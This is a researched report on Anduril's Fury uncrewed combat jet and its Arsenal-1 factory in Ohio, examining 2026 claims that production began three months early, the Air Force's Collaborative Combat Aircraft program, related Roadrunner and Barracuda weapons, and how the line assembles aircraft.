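# Anduril's Early Start on Fury Combat Drone Production and the US-China Race

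## What was reported in April 2026 and the program behind it

On 23 March 2026, Anduril Industries, a defense company in Costa Mesa, California, said it had begun building the Fury at a new factory in Ohio. The Fury is an uncrewed jet that flies with AI software, and the US Air Force plans to send it into combat alongside piloted fighters. On 12 April, The New York Times published "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race", which cited the start of production in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule, as part of the Pentagon's effort to close a gap with China.

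The article covered the worldwide race to develop AI-powered autonomous weapons, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026). CSET analyst Emelia Probasco contributed to the article. The Turkish news site Harici retold the part about Anduril in *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*. According to Harici, the newspaper relied on three sources in defense and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had studied China's September 2025 military parade and judged that China and Russia had overtaken the US in work on uncrewed and autonomous systems. US officials then called on domestic companies to speed up production. Anduril started early, and the newspaper described its aircraft as a direct response to the systems shown at the parade.

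According to the same account, the newspaper conceded that it is hard to tell which country leads, which is in tension with the officials' verdict. The administration was also asking for more than $13 billion in extra money for autonomous systems, which gave officials a reason to describe a gap.

### Four claims in one report

The report claims that production of the Fury has begun, that it began three months early, that the aircraft is autonomous and AI-backed, and that the start of production is a response to China. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

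The claim that production began is the easiest to accept, though there was little evidence for it in March. *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) carried the company's announcement, but the magazine's reporter had toured the building a few days earlier, before work started, and found it largely empty apart from the workstations and a few cubicles. Anduril's social media post was a single line with a picture of the jet in flight, according to *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (The Aviationist, 2026). Much better evidence came on 27 July, when a finished aircraft came off the Ohio line, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026). Production began in March only in Ohio. Anduril had already been building the jet at a low rate in Costa Mesa, FlightGlobal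 reported, and at least two were flying in tests.

The claim that Anduril started production three months early was public before the newspaper printed it. The Aviationist published it on 24 March, citing reports that quoted company officials. A day earlier, Axios had given the company's original target as July 2026 in *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026). Harici puts the start in February, but Anduril's own date is safer because February fits neither the company's announcement nor a three-month lead on July.

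People close to the program tend to use weaker terms than "autonomous"; Stassis called the aircraft semi-autonomous. In *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, the Arms Control Association described the Air Force's idea of a jet that uses AI-enabled flight controls to seek out enemy interceptors and air defenses, then engages them on its own once a human pilot has authorized it. Not all of the AI comes from Anduril. The Air Force hired Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to supply the software that carries out missions, DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

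The claim about China has the least support. The closest on-the-record statement comes from John Malone, who runs Anduril's production of autonomous aircraft. He told reporters that the Air Force had "really motivated and encouraged industry" to have high volumes ready within the decade, according to *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (Breaking Defense, 2026). His remark confirms that officials pressed industry to hurry, but it doesn't link that pressure to a parade or mention China by name. The newspaper's claim, as Harici relays it, ties an early start in Ohio to something officials saw in September 2025. That is more specific than saying the factory is a response to China, which is loosely true of any factory for these jets because the Air Force has cited China to justify the program since its first budget request.

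### Anduril

Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017 with Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm, Brian Schimpf and Joe Chen. Luckey had developed the Oculus Rift, a virtual reality headset, and sold the company behind it to Facebook for $2 billion at age 21. Chen also came from Oculus, while the other three had worked at Palantir, a data analytics company, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. Schimpf is the chief executive. Grimm, the chief operating officer, did much of the talking when reporters visited the Ohio factory.

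American weapons programs usually run on government money from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Anduril's founders wanted to pay for development themselves and then offer the government a product. The Fury only partly fits this model because the Air Force helped pay for the prototypes. Still, this approach explains how Anduril could open a production line in March 2026 without a production order. It also gives the company a commercial reason to publicize an early start, because Anduril pitches itself to investors and the Pentagon as delivering faster than established firms.

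That pitch has attracted a lot of money. By mid-2025, investors valued Anduril at nearly half as much as Northrop Grumman or General Dynamics, two of the oldest defense companies, according to Fortune, although Reuters still placed it among a growing group of "small defense firms" in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026). Anduril raised another $5 billion in May 2026, according to the data firm Preqin. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, names Anduril and Palantir as the two companies leading the growth in Pentagon contracts for AI systems. Anduril also keeps expanding into new businesses. In October 2026 it committed $3.7 billion to a Maryland shipyard for submarine components, as Gomes and Tiwary reported in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (2026). Three weeks later it announced a line of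 laptops, which Harper described in *Anduril expanding into laptop manufacturing in partnership with Qualcomm* (2026).

Anduril's record with working weapons is disputed. Semafor cited a Reuters investigation that found some of the company's drones had performed worse in testing and combat than its claims of battlefield readiness suggested. Reuters had interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees. Breaking Defense mentioned critics who see "flash but not substance" in the company and were waiting to see how the Fury line would perform.

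Anduril acquired the Fury in 2023 when it bought Blue Force Technologies, which had developed a large uncrewed aircraft of that name, and then invested in turning it into a combat jet for the Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Anduril often says that it went from a clean-sheet design to the first flight in 556 days. The flight took place on 31 October 2025, so the count begins in late April 2024, the month the Air Force chose Anduril to build test aircraft and at least four months after the purchase. The figure may well be a fair measure of how long the prototype took, but it leaves out whatever Anduril learned from the design it had bought.

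### What a Collaborative Combat Aircraft is for

The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because crewed combat aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and fly. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force when the program began, said the country couldn't afford an Air Force that bought only the current crewed fighters. The proposed solution is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters, takes direction from their pilots and costs much less.

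Kendall compared CCAs to remotely controlled versions of the targeting pods, jamming pods and missiles that fighters already carry under their wings, the U.S. Air Force reported in *Kendall outlines clear path for modernizing Air, Space Forces* (2023). The pilot gets more weapons and sensors, some of which can fly ahead into places where nobody wants to send a person. The Congressional Research Service lists air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and surveillance as possible missions. The Air Force is buying CCAs in groups called increments, and the Fury belongs to Increment 1, which concentrates on air-to-air missions, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

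Officials have aimed for each CCA to cost roughly a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or about $30 million, and say they are beating that target, DefenseScoop reported. They expect further savings after purchase. Fighter pilots have to fly constantly to stay in practice, but crews could train with CCAs largely in simulation, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance.

The Air Force hopes to get "affordable mass", meaning large numbers of aircraft cheap enough that a commander can risk losing some. Mass matters because China has built long-range missiles and dense air defenses that make it dangerous for American aircraft to come close, and a small fleet of very expensive fighters gives those defenses few targets. A formation that mixes crewed fighters with CCAs could overwhelm the defenses, or at least confuse enemy pilots about what they are facing. The Air Force also wants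 to spread its aircraft across many bases instead of a few large ones, and CCAs at the outlying bases could add sensors and long-range weapons.

Most of this was a forecast when the Air Force committed to it. Kendall acknowledged in 2023 that the service had no experience fighting this way and would have to learn through experiments.

### From the 2023 budget request to two companies

The Air Force had announced its interest in CCAs by early 2022, and Kendall outlined the program in a speech in Aurora, Colorado, on 7 March 2023. He said the coming budget request to Congress would include money to develop CCAs together with a new crewed fighter, Next-Generation Air Dominance (NGAD). He called the country's main competitor "China, China, China".

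The planned total of about 1,000 aircraft comes from the same speech. Kendall assumed two CCAs for each of 200 NGAD fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s:

2 × 200 + 2 × 300 = 1,000

The total was based on rough inputs. Kendall called the choice of 300 F-35s, out of the Air Force's goal of 1,763, "somewhat arbitrary". He had earlier spoken of as many as five CCAs for each crewed fighter, which would have meant 2,500 for the same 500 fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that Kendall presented the total as a planning assumption for working out units, training ranges and maintenance, and warned against reading it as the number the service meant to own.

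The Air Force soon dropped the warning. Its account of the speech said that CCAs "will number about 1,000", and thirteen months later it described an aim of "at least 1,000". Nearer-term plans have been smaller. The Air Force intended to order more than 100 aircraft for Increment 1 over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in September 2026 Troy Meink, the current Secretary, spoke of having at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. Comparisons of the Ohio factory's output with "the 1,000 planned" rely on a staff calculation from 2023.

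Early in 2024 the Air Force gave initial contracts to five companies: Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which are very large military aircraft makers; General Atomics, which had long experience with large drones; and Anduril, which was seven years old. In April 2024 the Air Force kept funding only Anduril and General Atomics, as it announced in *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*.

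The awards to Anduril and General Atomics funded detailed designs and "production representative test articles", which are aircraft close enough to the final version for test results to carry over. The other three companies stayed in a pool of more than 20 suppliers and could still compete for the Increment 1 production contract. The Air Force put off the production decision to fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026, and promised a fully operational capability before the end of the decade. Anduril opened its Ohio line while that decision was still pending. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered aircraft from both companies, as Novelly reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026).

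### Fury, YFQ-44A and FQ-44A

Fury is Anduril's name for the base design, which it also offers to European buyers through a partnership with the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. YFQ-44A is the U.S. Air Force's designation for the prototype. The Air Force explained the designation in its March 2025 announcement, *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*. Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed aircraft, while 44 is the design number and A marks the first version. General Atomics' competing aircraft became the YFQ-42A. These were the first uncrewed aircraft the Air Force had designated as fighters, though General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, acknowledged that this might be "just symbolic".

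The Air Force said it would drop the Y from the YFQ-44A designation once the aircraft entered production. Anduril announced production in March 2026, but the Air Force still classed the aircraft as a prototype for nearly three more months. Anduril was counting from the first assembly work in its factory, while the Air Force seems to have been counting from a contract. The Air Force's production contract in June was for the FQ-44A, though Stassis still called the first jet off the Ohio line a YFQ-44A in late July, and Meink announced "FQ-44A Fury" as the official name only in September. The physical differences may turn out to be small, since company officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that production aircraft would closely resemble the ones already built.

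## Which Anduril weapons the Ohio factory is meant to build

The early start in March 2026 applied only to the Fury, but Anduril plans to build several weapons at the Ohio factory, which it calls Arsenal-1. FlightGlobal reported that when Anduril chose the site in January 2025, it aimed to deliver thousands of autonomous weapons a year from there and did not limit the plant to one product. Anduril hopes to build 150 Furies a year, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026), so nearly all of the planned thousands would have to be smaller, cheaper weapons.

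According to Breaking Defense, Anduril officials told reporters in March 2026 that the factory's first building would be making three products besides the Fury by the end of the year: the Roadrunner drone, the Barracuda cruise missile and a classified platform. Axios wrote only that workers would make them "eventually", and mistakenly described the Barracuda as a jet engine.

### The Fury

In the late 2010s, Blue Force Technologies, the Fury's original developer, proposed it as a drone that would play the enemy in Air Force pilot training. According to *Anduril FQ-44 Fury* (Parsch, 2025), it would imitate the newest generation of enemy fighters and fly more missions than crewed aircraft could. The design had a single turbofan engine, some features to make it harder to detect, and room for interchangeable payloads. In early 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Blue Force a contract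 to develop it, so the Fury was receiving public money well before Anduril owned it.

Blue Force always thought the aircraft could be used for more than training. It suggested surveillance missions, and one of its illustrations showed a Fury with air-to-air missiles mounted on the outside. Anduril turned the design toward combat as soon as it bought Blue Force.

The Fury is small for a fighter. Parsch estimates that the prototype is 6.1 meters long with a wingspan of 5.2 meters, but warns that published figures vary. An F-16 is about 15 meters long, though WYSU called the Fury "F-16-like". Parsch puts the Fury's top speed at Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound, and its ceiling at about 15,200 meters.

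The Fury uses a commercial business-jet engine, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Anduril can therefore buy an existing engine instead of waiting for a new military one. The drawback is that the Fury is slower than a crewed fighter such as the F-35, which can fly well above the speed of sound.

Anduril hasn't published the Fury's range, weight or endurance. Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production for the Air Force’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) relays the company's announcement of the June 2026 production contract, which mentioned long range, a large combat radius and enough payload for combat missions but gave no figures. Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly to carry out a mission and still return. It matters a great deal in the Pacific, where American bases are either far from the likely fighting or within reach of Chinese missiles, and without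 a figure it's unclear which of those bases a Fury could use.

The Fury carries its weapons externally. This keeps the airframe small and simple, but the exposed weapons add drag and make an aircraft designed to be hard to detect more visible to radar. D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, reported that in September 2026 Anduril attached several air-to-ground weapons to the Fury, which has an air-to-air role, to see whether they fit. A fit check doesn't show whether the aircraft can release those weapons safely or hit targets with them.

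### The Roadrunner

The Roadrunner is a jet-powered drone that shoots down other drones. It takes off and lands vertically, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*, so it needs no runway. It flies itself after launch and can return and land for reuse if there is nothing to attack. A conventional interceptor missile can't be reused after it is fired, which makes false alarms expensive.

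In October 2024 Anduril announced a Pentagon contract of about $250 million for more than 500 Roadrunners and electronic jamming equipment. The price of each Roadrunner was therefore at most about $500,000, and probably lower because the contract also paid for the jammers.

### The Barracuda

The Barracuda is a family of jet-powered cruise missiles in several sizes. Most recent orders and agreements concern the Barracuda-500M, which carries a 100-pound payload more than 500 nautical miles (926 km), according to an Anduril announcement republished by ASDNews (2026). The Aviationist (2026) reported a listed speed of 190 to 500 knots, which makes it slower than the Fury.

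In the ground-launched version, a standard 20-foot shipping container holds up to 16 missiles. Soldiers load the container at a depot and move it to the launch site. An operator then uses software to select targets, choose missiles and launch them. A rocket booster gets each missile into the air.

A human therefore picks the target before the basic missile leaves its container. Anduril also offers optional software, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which it says lets the missiles cooperate and act autonomously to help them survive and hit large groups of targets. Anduril doesn't say in its announcement whether missiles with this software could choose or change targets in flight, which is the main question for people worried about autonomous weapons.

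Anduril says workers can assemble one of these missiles in 30 hours with ten common hand tools. If that means 30 hours of labor, about 15 full-time workers could assemble 1,000 missiles a year. Assembly would then be a minor constraint, and the supply of parts would matter more. Spending on the boosters fits this reading. Anduril has put $75 million of private money and $58 million of government money into a rocket motor plant in Mississippi.

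According to *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026), the Air Force wants to buy cruise missiles by the thousand, at prices low enough that it can fire many for less than one used to cost. The Army has a similar aim. On 13 May 2026, the Pentagon and Anduril announced a framework agreement for at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracudas over three years, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027. Anduril also promised more than 60 container launchers in 2027. Together they could hold about 960 missiles, nearly the minimum number due in an average year.

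Army Times (2026), citing the company, reported that Anduril "will supply" at least 1,000 missiles a year. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, committed to less. Its announcement said the agreements with Anduril and three other makers of low-cost missiles set terms for future fixed-price production contracts. It planned to buy test missiles from all four companies starting in June 2026 and then assess how useful they were to the military. The agreements fix unit costs for 2027 through 2029, but the department didn't publish those costs.

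A July 2026 agreement covers Barracudas launched from aircraft, either from racks or from pallets dropped out of cargo planes. The Pentagon intends to buy up to 8,000 missiles a year, Airforce Technology reported, though that total seems to include other manufacturers' missiles. The wider Air Force program calls for 28,000 missiles in its first five years, an average of 5,600 a year across all the companies, and Congress still has to approve the money. The agreements don't commit anyone to buying missiles until contracts are signed, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril, CoAspire, Zone 5 Ink Multiyear Frameworks For Low-Cost Cruise Missile Production*. They still give the companies enough confidence to plan long production runs with suppliers.

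Janes reported that Poland agreed to produce the Barracuda-500M with Anduril at a plant in Bydgoszcz, so some of the demand for the missile may be met there instead of in Ohio. Latvia also plans to order Barracudas, according to *Latvia To Order Anduril's Barracuda Cruise Missile For Long-Range Strike Capability* (Newdick, 2026).

### The classified platform

Almost nothing about the classified product is public. Anduril planned to build it in a separate part of the first building, according to Breaking Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that construction for "a separate weapons program" was under way behind a wall when reporters toured the factory in March. That program may have been the classified product, but the magazine didn't identify it.

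Breaking Defense used the word "platform", which in military writing usually means an aircraft, vehicle or ship that carries weapons or sensors. Other reporters at the time wrote "program" or "project", so "platform" is weak evidence of what Anduril is building.

### Had the other lines started by December 2026?

No public report shows that Anduril had started making Roadrunners, Barracudas or the classified product in Ohio by early December 2026, a few weeks before its deadline. The company might not disclose production of the classified product, but it would have little reason to hide the other two after publicizing the start of Fury production.

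The factory's main building was still unfinished and its second was a shell when Anduril celebrated the first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July, WYSU reported. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, spoke of "so many other products that are going to be built" there.

By 19 October the site had more than 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). In March Anduril had expected to employ 250 by the end of the year, so hiring was ahead of plan. Some of the extra workers could be preparing other lines, or they could just as easily be working on the Fury. The company's announcement of the milestone didn't mention a new product.

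Anduril was already making Barracudas in Southern California, where it had spent more than $40 million on a dedicated factory that opened in early 2026. In May it said production would "ultimately" shift to Ohio. Airforce Technology, reporting on the July agreement, said the move would happen later in 2026. Quwa reported that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the first missiles in the Air Force's low-cost program were on track to begin production in the fall. Three companies are in that program and Anduril had a working factory in California, so his remark was not necessarily about Arsenal-1.

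A delay in Ohio wouldn't necessarily hold up the Army's missiles. Defense Daily reported that an Anduril official told an Air Force conference the company's Costa Mesa plant could make up to 2,000 Barracuda-500s a year. That is twice the Army's annual minimum. The official expected Ohio to make the rest of a possible 5,000 a year by the end of 2026. Anduril later raised its target to "high single-digit thousands" a year by the same date. The new California factory may have raised the 2,000 limit, but the higher target would be hard to reach without Ohio.

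### The $20 billion Army agreement

On 13 March 2026, ten days before Anduril announced the start of Fury production, the Army awarded the company a contract worth up to $20 billion. The Fury is an Air Force aircraft with its own contracts, so the Army's money is not paying for the jets in Ohio, though some accounts imply that it is.

The Army agreement mostly simplifies purchases the government was already making. The Pentagon had been managing more than 120 separate purchases of Anduril's commercial products, and the new contract puts them under one set of terms with agreed prices and volume discounts, according to the U.S. Army (2026). The contract covers software, hardware, computing infrastructure and support services. It runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for another five.

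The Army described the $20 billion as the contract's maximum potential value and said it hadn't committed that amount. Mathews (2026) reported in *A turning point at the Pentagon* that the first order under the agreement was for $87 million, less than half of one percent of the maximum. The Army also said the contract wouldn't replace competition in future programs, so Anduril must still compete with rivals for new weapons.

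The agreement's most immediate purpose is defense against drones. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs a joint counter-drone task force, said the agreement would give the military and other agencies a common command system. Of the products planned for Ohio, the Roadrunner would fit that purpose best, though the Army didn't mention it when it announced the deal.

Fixed prices make the agreement riskier for Anduril than its size suggests. The company keeps the savings if an order costs less than expected, but it must cover any overruns. Mathews points to Boeing's KC-46 tanker, a fixed-price program on which technical problems cost Boeing more than $7 billion. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said the goal was to take that risk away from the government.

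Arsenal-2 is Anduril's planned submarine-parts shipyard, according to Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). Despite its name, it isn't a second phase of the Ohio factory.

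## How early production started

Anduril announced on 23 March 2026 that it had started building the Fury in Ohio. The Aviationist reported that production started three months ahead of schedule, while DroneXL (2026) reported "roughly four months". Defense One's *Anduril*, published a few days before the announcement, gave the lead only as "months".

To check how early production started, a reader has to find every date the company published, identify the event each one refers to, and calculate the difference between dates for the same event. Most mistakes come from confusing the events. Finishing the factory, starting assembly, and completing the first aircraft happen on different dates, so a company can be early for one and late for another.

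### The published dates

Anduril first gave a date on 16 January 2025, when it announced that it had picked Ohio. Anduril (2025) wrote that, if state and local authorities approved the project, "the first products will be manufactured beginning in July 2026". The Ohio Governor's Office was a little more careful, calling July 2026 a target in *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal” for Essential National Security*. Neither announcement named the Fury, so starting production of any Anduril weapon would have met that date.

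The day before, Anduril's chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, told reporters that construction would finish in 2025, according to Rosenberg in *Anduril selects Columbus, Ohio to house Arsenal-1 ‘hyperscale' factory*. Brose presumably meant the first building, since Anduril plans to keep adding buildings until 2035. The company missed the 2025 date even for that building, and in January 2026 it still described the work as "well underway". None of the three outlets that called Anduril early mentioned the construction date.

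In late January 2026, Anduril moved up the start of production. Jarrell (2026), in *Anduril shares update on Arsenal-1 project in Pickaway County*, reported that the company had hired more than 50 people to begin production in the second quarter. Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril's Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead* gave the same quarter. Chomsky, in *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio, confirming planned expansion of U.S. defense*, wrote "by the second quarter", which allows an earlier start. The January update also named the Fury as Arsenal-1's first product.

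On Wednesday 18 March, Jason Levin, an Anduril senior vice president of engineering, told Defense One that production would start "in a matter of days". A company spokesperson didn't immediately give a date. Officials who showed reporters around the factory that week spoke of starting by the end of the month. A heavy-duty dolly at the first workstation had not yet received its first Fury frame, according to Scioto Post's *Anduril Ahead of Schedule on Pickaway County Facility, Prepares to Build “Fury”*.

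Anduril announced the start of production on Monday 23 March. Air & Space Forces Magazine joined a press tour on 19 March, before work began, so production started no more than four days before the announcement. The Aviationist dated the company's social media post 24 March, possibly because a post from Monday evening in the United States would carry Tuesday's date in Europe.

### Counting the days

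Anduril's targets named a month and a quarter, not a day, so each one gives a range.

| Target | Day to count to | Days after 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 (published January 2026) | 1 April | 9 |
| | 30 June | 99 |
| July 2026 (published January 2025) | 1 July | 100 |
| | 31 July | 130 |

A hundred days is about 3.3 months and 130 days is about 4.3, which accounts for both published figures. DroneXL may also have counted from March to July by the names of the months. "Three months" is the better description because a start on 1 July would have been on time, so only the days before that date count as early.

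The lead looks respectable as a share of the whole schedule. There were 531 days between the January 2025 announcement and 1 July 2026, and Anduril took 431, about 19 percent less.

Production may have started as few as nine days ahead of the target Anduril gave in January 2026. If the company was then planning to start on 1 April, 91 of the 100 days gained were already in its public plan two months before the announcement. If it was planning to start in late June, nearly all of the gain came after January. Anduril didn't publish a more exact date, so we can't tell which is right. Most outlets reasonably measured from the original target, but a reader who sees only "three months ahead of schedule" could easily think that Anduril gained all three months in the spring.

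Anduril also set the July 2026 deadline itself, so it could have left enough slack that beating it would mean little. Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL, however, thought the date "read as aspirational marketing" when Anduril first announced it, which is some evidence that the schedule was not loose.

Production started ahead of the factory's schedule, not the Air Force program's. The Aviationist saw the early start as a sign of the Air Force's "steady execution" of the CCA program, but the Air Force hadn't yet decided whether to put the Fury into production. Aviation Week reported that, as of mid-January, Anduril's investment in the site still depended on winning large production orders, starting with an Air Force order for the Fury.

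### One target, two events

JobsOhio's *First Ohio-Built Fury Rolls Off Anduril's Arsenal-1 Production Line* (2026) applied the July 2026 target to two different events. JobsOhio wrote that Anduril began production three months ahead of the target, and that the first finished aircraft, on 27 July, fulfilled the same target. JobsOhio is a private nonprofit that promotes investment in Ohio, and it had planned to give the project a grant.

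The original wording, with products "manufactured beginning in July", fits a target for starting work better than one for finishing a product. On that reading, Anduril was 100 days early, which supports the claim of three months. But it had then promised something easier than a complete jet, and the finished aircraft has no published deadline. If the target was instead for a finished product, Anduril met it four days before the end of July and wasn't meaningfully early.

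JobsOhio counted 557 days from the factory's announcement to the first finished aircraft. That count is unrelated to the 556 days Anduril advertises for taking the Fury from design to first flight.

### The mistaken February date

The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, dated 12 April, correctly put the start of manufacturing in March ("last month"), but Harici's retelling put it in February. The newspaper attributed its sentence about the early start to one unnamed defense official, and the timing it gave matches the company's own dates.

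Two events in February may have caused the confusion. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the Times an interview that month, which the same article mentions a few paragraphs later. On 24 February, the software company Shield AI also released a video of a Fury being fitted with wings, control surfaces and panels. The Aviationist identified that aircraft as the first prototype. The Fury had first flown in October 2025, so the footage was months old and unrelated to the Ohio line.

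### Was it production?

Levin told Defense One that Anduril was "moving production" of the jet to Ohio, which fits FlightGlobal's description of low-rate production in Costa Mesa. Anduril has said it went from clean-sheet design to a fully built aircraft in 365 days. If that count begins on the same day as the 556 days to first flight, the company had a complete Fury by late April 2025, eleven months before it started production in Ohio.

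Anduril hasn't disclosed how many Fury drones it built in California. The Aviationist knew of two, with tail numbers 25-1001 and 25-1003. The missing number suggests that a third aircraft existed or was planned, but this is weak evidence.

Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the 30 workers who launched the Ohio line began training in California in summer 2025. When production started in March, Anduril therefore had a design that already flew and a crew that had practiced building it. This makes an early start more believable but also less remarkable, because much of the work that usually delays a new aircraft was already done elsewhere.

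Trade reporters disagreed about what the Ohio crew was building. The Aviationist wrote that the Fury had entered "serial production", while Trimble, in *Anduril Starts Building CCA Prototypes In Ohio*, reported that the company had started to assemble "additional prototypes". Chomsky, in *Anduril starts YFQ-44 prototype assembly at Arsenal-1 facility*, explained that those prototypes were meant for the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. The Air Force had announced in September 2024 that it would buy more prototypes for the unit.

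The contracts support Trimble's account. Breaking Defense reported in March that Anduril was working under its 2024 contract and would not say how many aircraft the contract covered. Anduril did not receive the production order until June, so an aircraft it started in March was either a prototype under the 2024 contract or a jet built at the company's own risk in the hope of an order.

Anduril's announcement could be accurate even if the first aircraft were prototypes, because a production line is a way of building, with a fixed sequence of workstations and the same tasks repeated on each aircraft. Building prototypes this way helps workers find faulty steps and late parts before the large orders arrive. However, the term "serial production" was premature on 24 March, because no aircraft had yet come off the Ohio line.

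Breaking Defense and Air & Space Forces Magazine joined a tour of Anduril's Ohio factory before assembly started. Breaking Defense published a picture of a Fury on the line and called it a prototype. Air & Space Forces Magazine photographed an aircraft there on 19 March and called it a model. Neither picture shows that a Fury had been built at the factory.

### From first assembly to full-rate production

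Start of production is the day assembly begins on a line. It is the easiest milestone to reach and the hardest for an outsider to verify, since a company can declare it once the first pieces of an airframe are at the first workstation. Reaching it doesn't show that suppliers can deliver every part or that the whole line works.

Workers in Ohio finished their first aircraft 126 days after the announcement, and by then they had installed every major system at least once. One aircraft is little evidence of how fast the line can run, because workers can give the first one as much time and attention as it needs.

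A finished aircraft is delivered only after the Air Force has inspected and accepted it. JobsOhio overlooked this step when it praised the project's speed, writing that new aircraft factories usually take three to five years from announcement to first delivery and that Ohio "did it in less than two". By 27 July, Anduril had finished an aircraft but not delivered one. Delivery can follow soon after if the aircraft passes its checks, or much later if the inspectors find faults. Entry into service comes later still, since a unit needs trained people, spare parts and enough aircraft to operate.

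Full-rate production means building at the planned maximum pace. American weapons programs normally start with low-rate production, which supplies aircraft for testing and gives the factory time to fix its process. The Pentagon then decides separately whether to move to the full rate. In January 2025, Anduril announced that the Ohio site would eventually handle "full rate production" of most of its products. It gave no date for reaching that rate, so there is no schedule for judging whether the company is early or late.

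Starting assembly early brings later milestones forward only if delays don't cancel the lead. Had Anduril started on 1 July and taken the same 126 days, its first Ohio aircraft would have come out on 4 November 2026, about three months later than it did. The early start may have saved less time than that, because a crew starting in July would have had a more complete building and more time to collect parts, and might have worked faster.

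## How the Fury is assembled and how fast the line can run

Anduril says its Ohio line can build up to 150 Furies a year, and by early December 2026 it had publicly shown one. The 150 is a capacity that assumes a full staff and a steady supply of parts, and the company may not have displayed every aircraft it has built, so neither number is a production rate. How fast the factory can work depends on the steps in assembling each aircraft and how long each step takes.

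### Designing the aircraft for assembly

An aircraft's design determines much of its build time. Anduril officials told Breaking Defense that they had chosen aluminum over titanium for the airframe, used ordinary commercial components where they could, and avoided castings and forgings. Titanium is slow and expensive to machine. A casting is metal poured into a mold, and a forging is metal pressed into shape. Both can be very strong, but each part needs its own mold or die and few suppliers work to aircraft standards, so a buyer may wait many months.

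Inside Unmanned Systems listed carbon-fiber surfaces, instead of aluminum ones, among the choices that Anduril says simplify assembly. The two accounts are consistent if the Fury has an aluminum frame under a carbon-fiber skin.

Anduril says that 94 percent of the Fury's components are commercially available and that the aircraft has about 5,000 "line item" parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A line item is normally one entry on the parts list, however many copies the aircraft needs. If the 94 percent refers to that list, about 300 entries are not commercially available, and a shortage of any one of them can delay an aircraft. Commercial parts can run short too, because business-jet makers buy engines from the same family as the Fury's Williams FJ44-4M, and some parts may depend on materials from China.

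Workers join the Fury's parts with mechanical fasteners instead of adhesive. Adhesive joints can be light and smooth, but workers have to prepare the surfaces, apply the adhesive correctly and wait for it to cure. Inspectors can also spot a missing bolt much more easily than a bad adhesive joint, which they may not be able to see.

Drilling holes for fasteners takes a lot of time on any aircraft. Workers traditionally clamp two parts together and drill through both so that the holes match. In full-size determinant assembly, the parts arrive predrilled and workers only have to line them up. This method became common in car factories, but aerospace companies have had mixed results with it, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Opens Doors Of The Fury's Future Home* (2026). Some had delays and cost overruns when they tried it on complicated shapes and advanced materials. Keith Flynn, Anduril's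 senior vice president of production, told the magazine that about a third of the holes in the first lot of Furies would be predrilled. The company could then extend the method, starting with the simplest shapes.

This plan is cautious for a company that advertises a new way of building aircraft. It means workers on the first lot still have to drill about two-thirds of the holes during assembly.

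Anduril took more of a risk with the landing gear. John Malone, the head of Fury production, told Axios that fitting the gear to a military aircraft is notoriously slow and complex, so the company builds its own simplified version. Landing gear has no backup if it fails, and a new design needs testing before anyone can rely on it. The extra engineering work beforehand saved Anduril time on the factory floor.

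Simple designs also help with hiring, because Anduril can train people from outside aerospace to do jobs that take less specialized skill. Flynn made this point in *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*, an article from the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members are short of workers.

### The 22 stations

The Fury line has 22 workstations, each with roughly the same amount of work. An aircraft stays at one station for a set time and then moves to the next.

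Workers assemble the aircraft's structure at the first four stations. They then install hydraulics, fuel systems and avionics (the aircraft's electronics). Malone told Breaking Defense that these jobs are harder than the structural work and account for most of the quality problems. Faults in these systems can also stay hidden, since a leaking fuel line may look fine until someone fills it, and by then other parts may block access to it.

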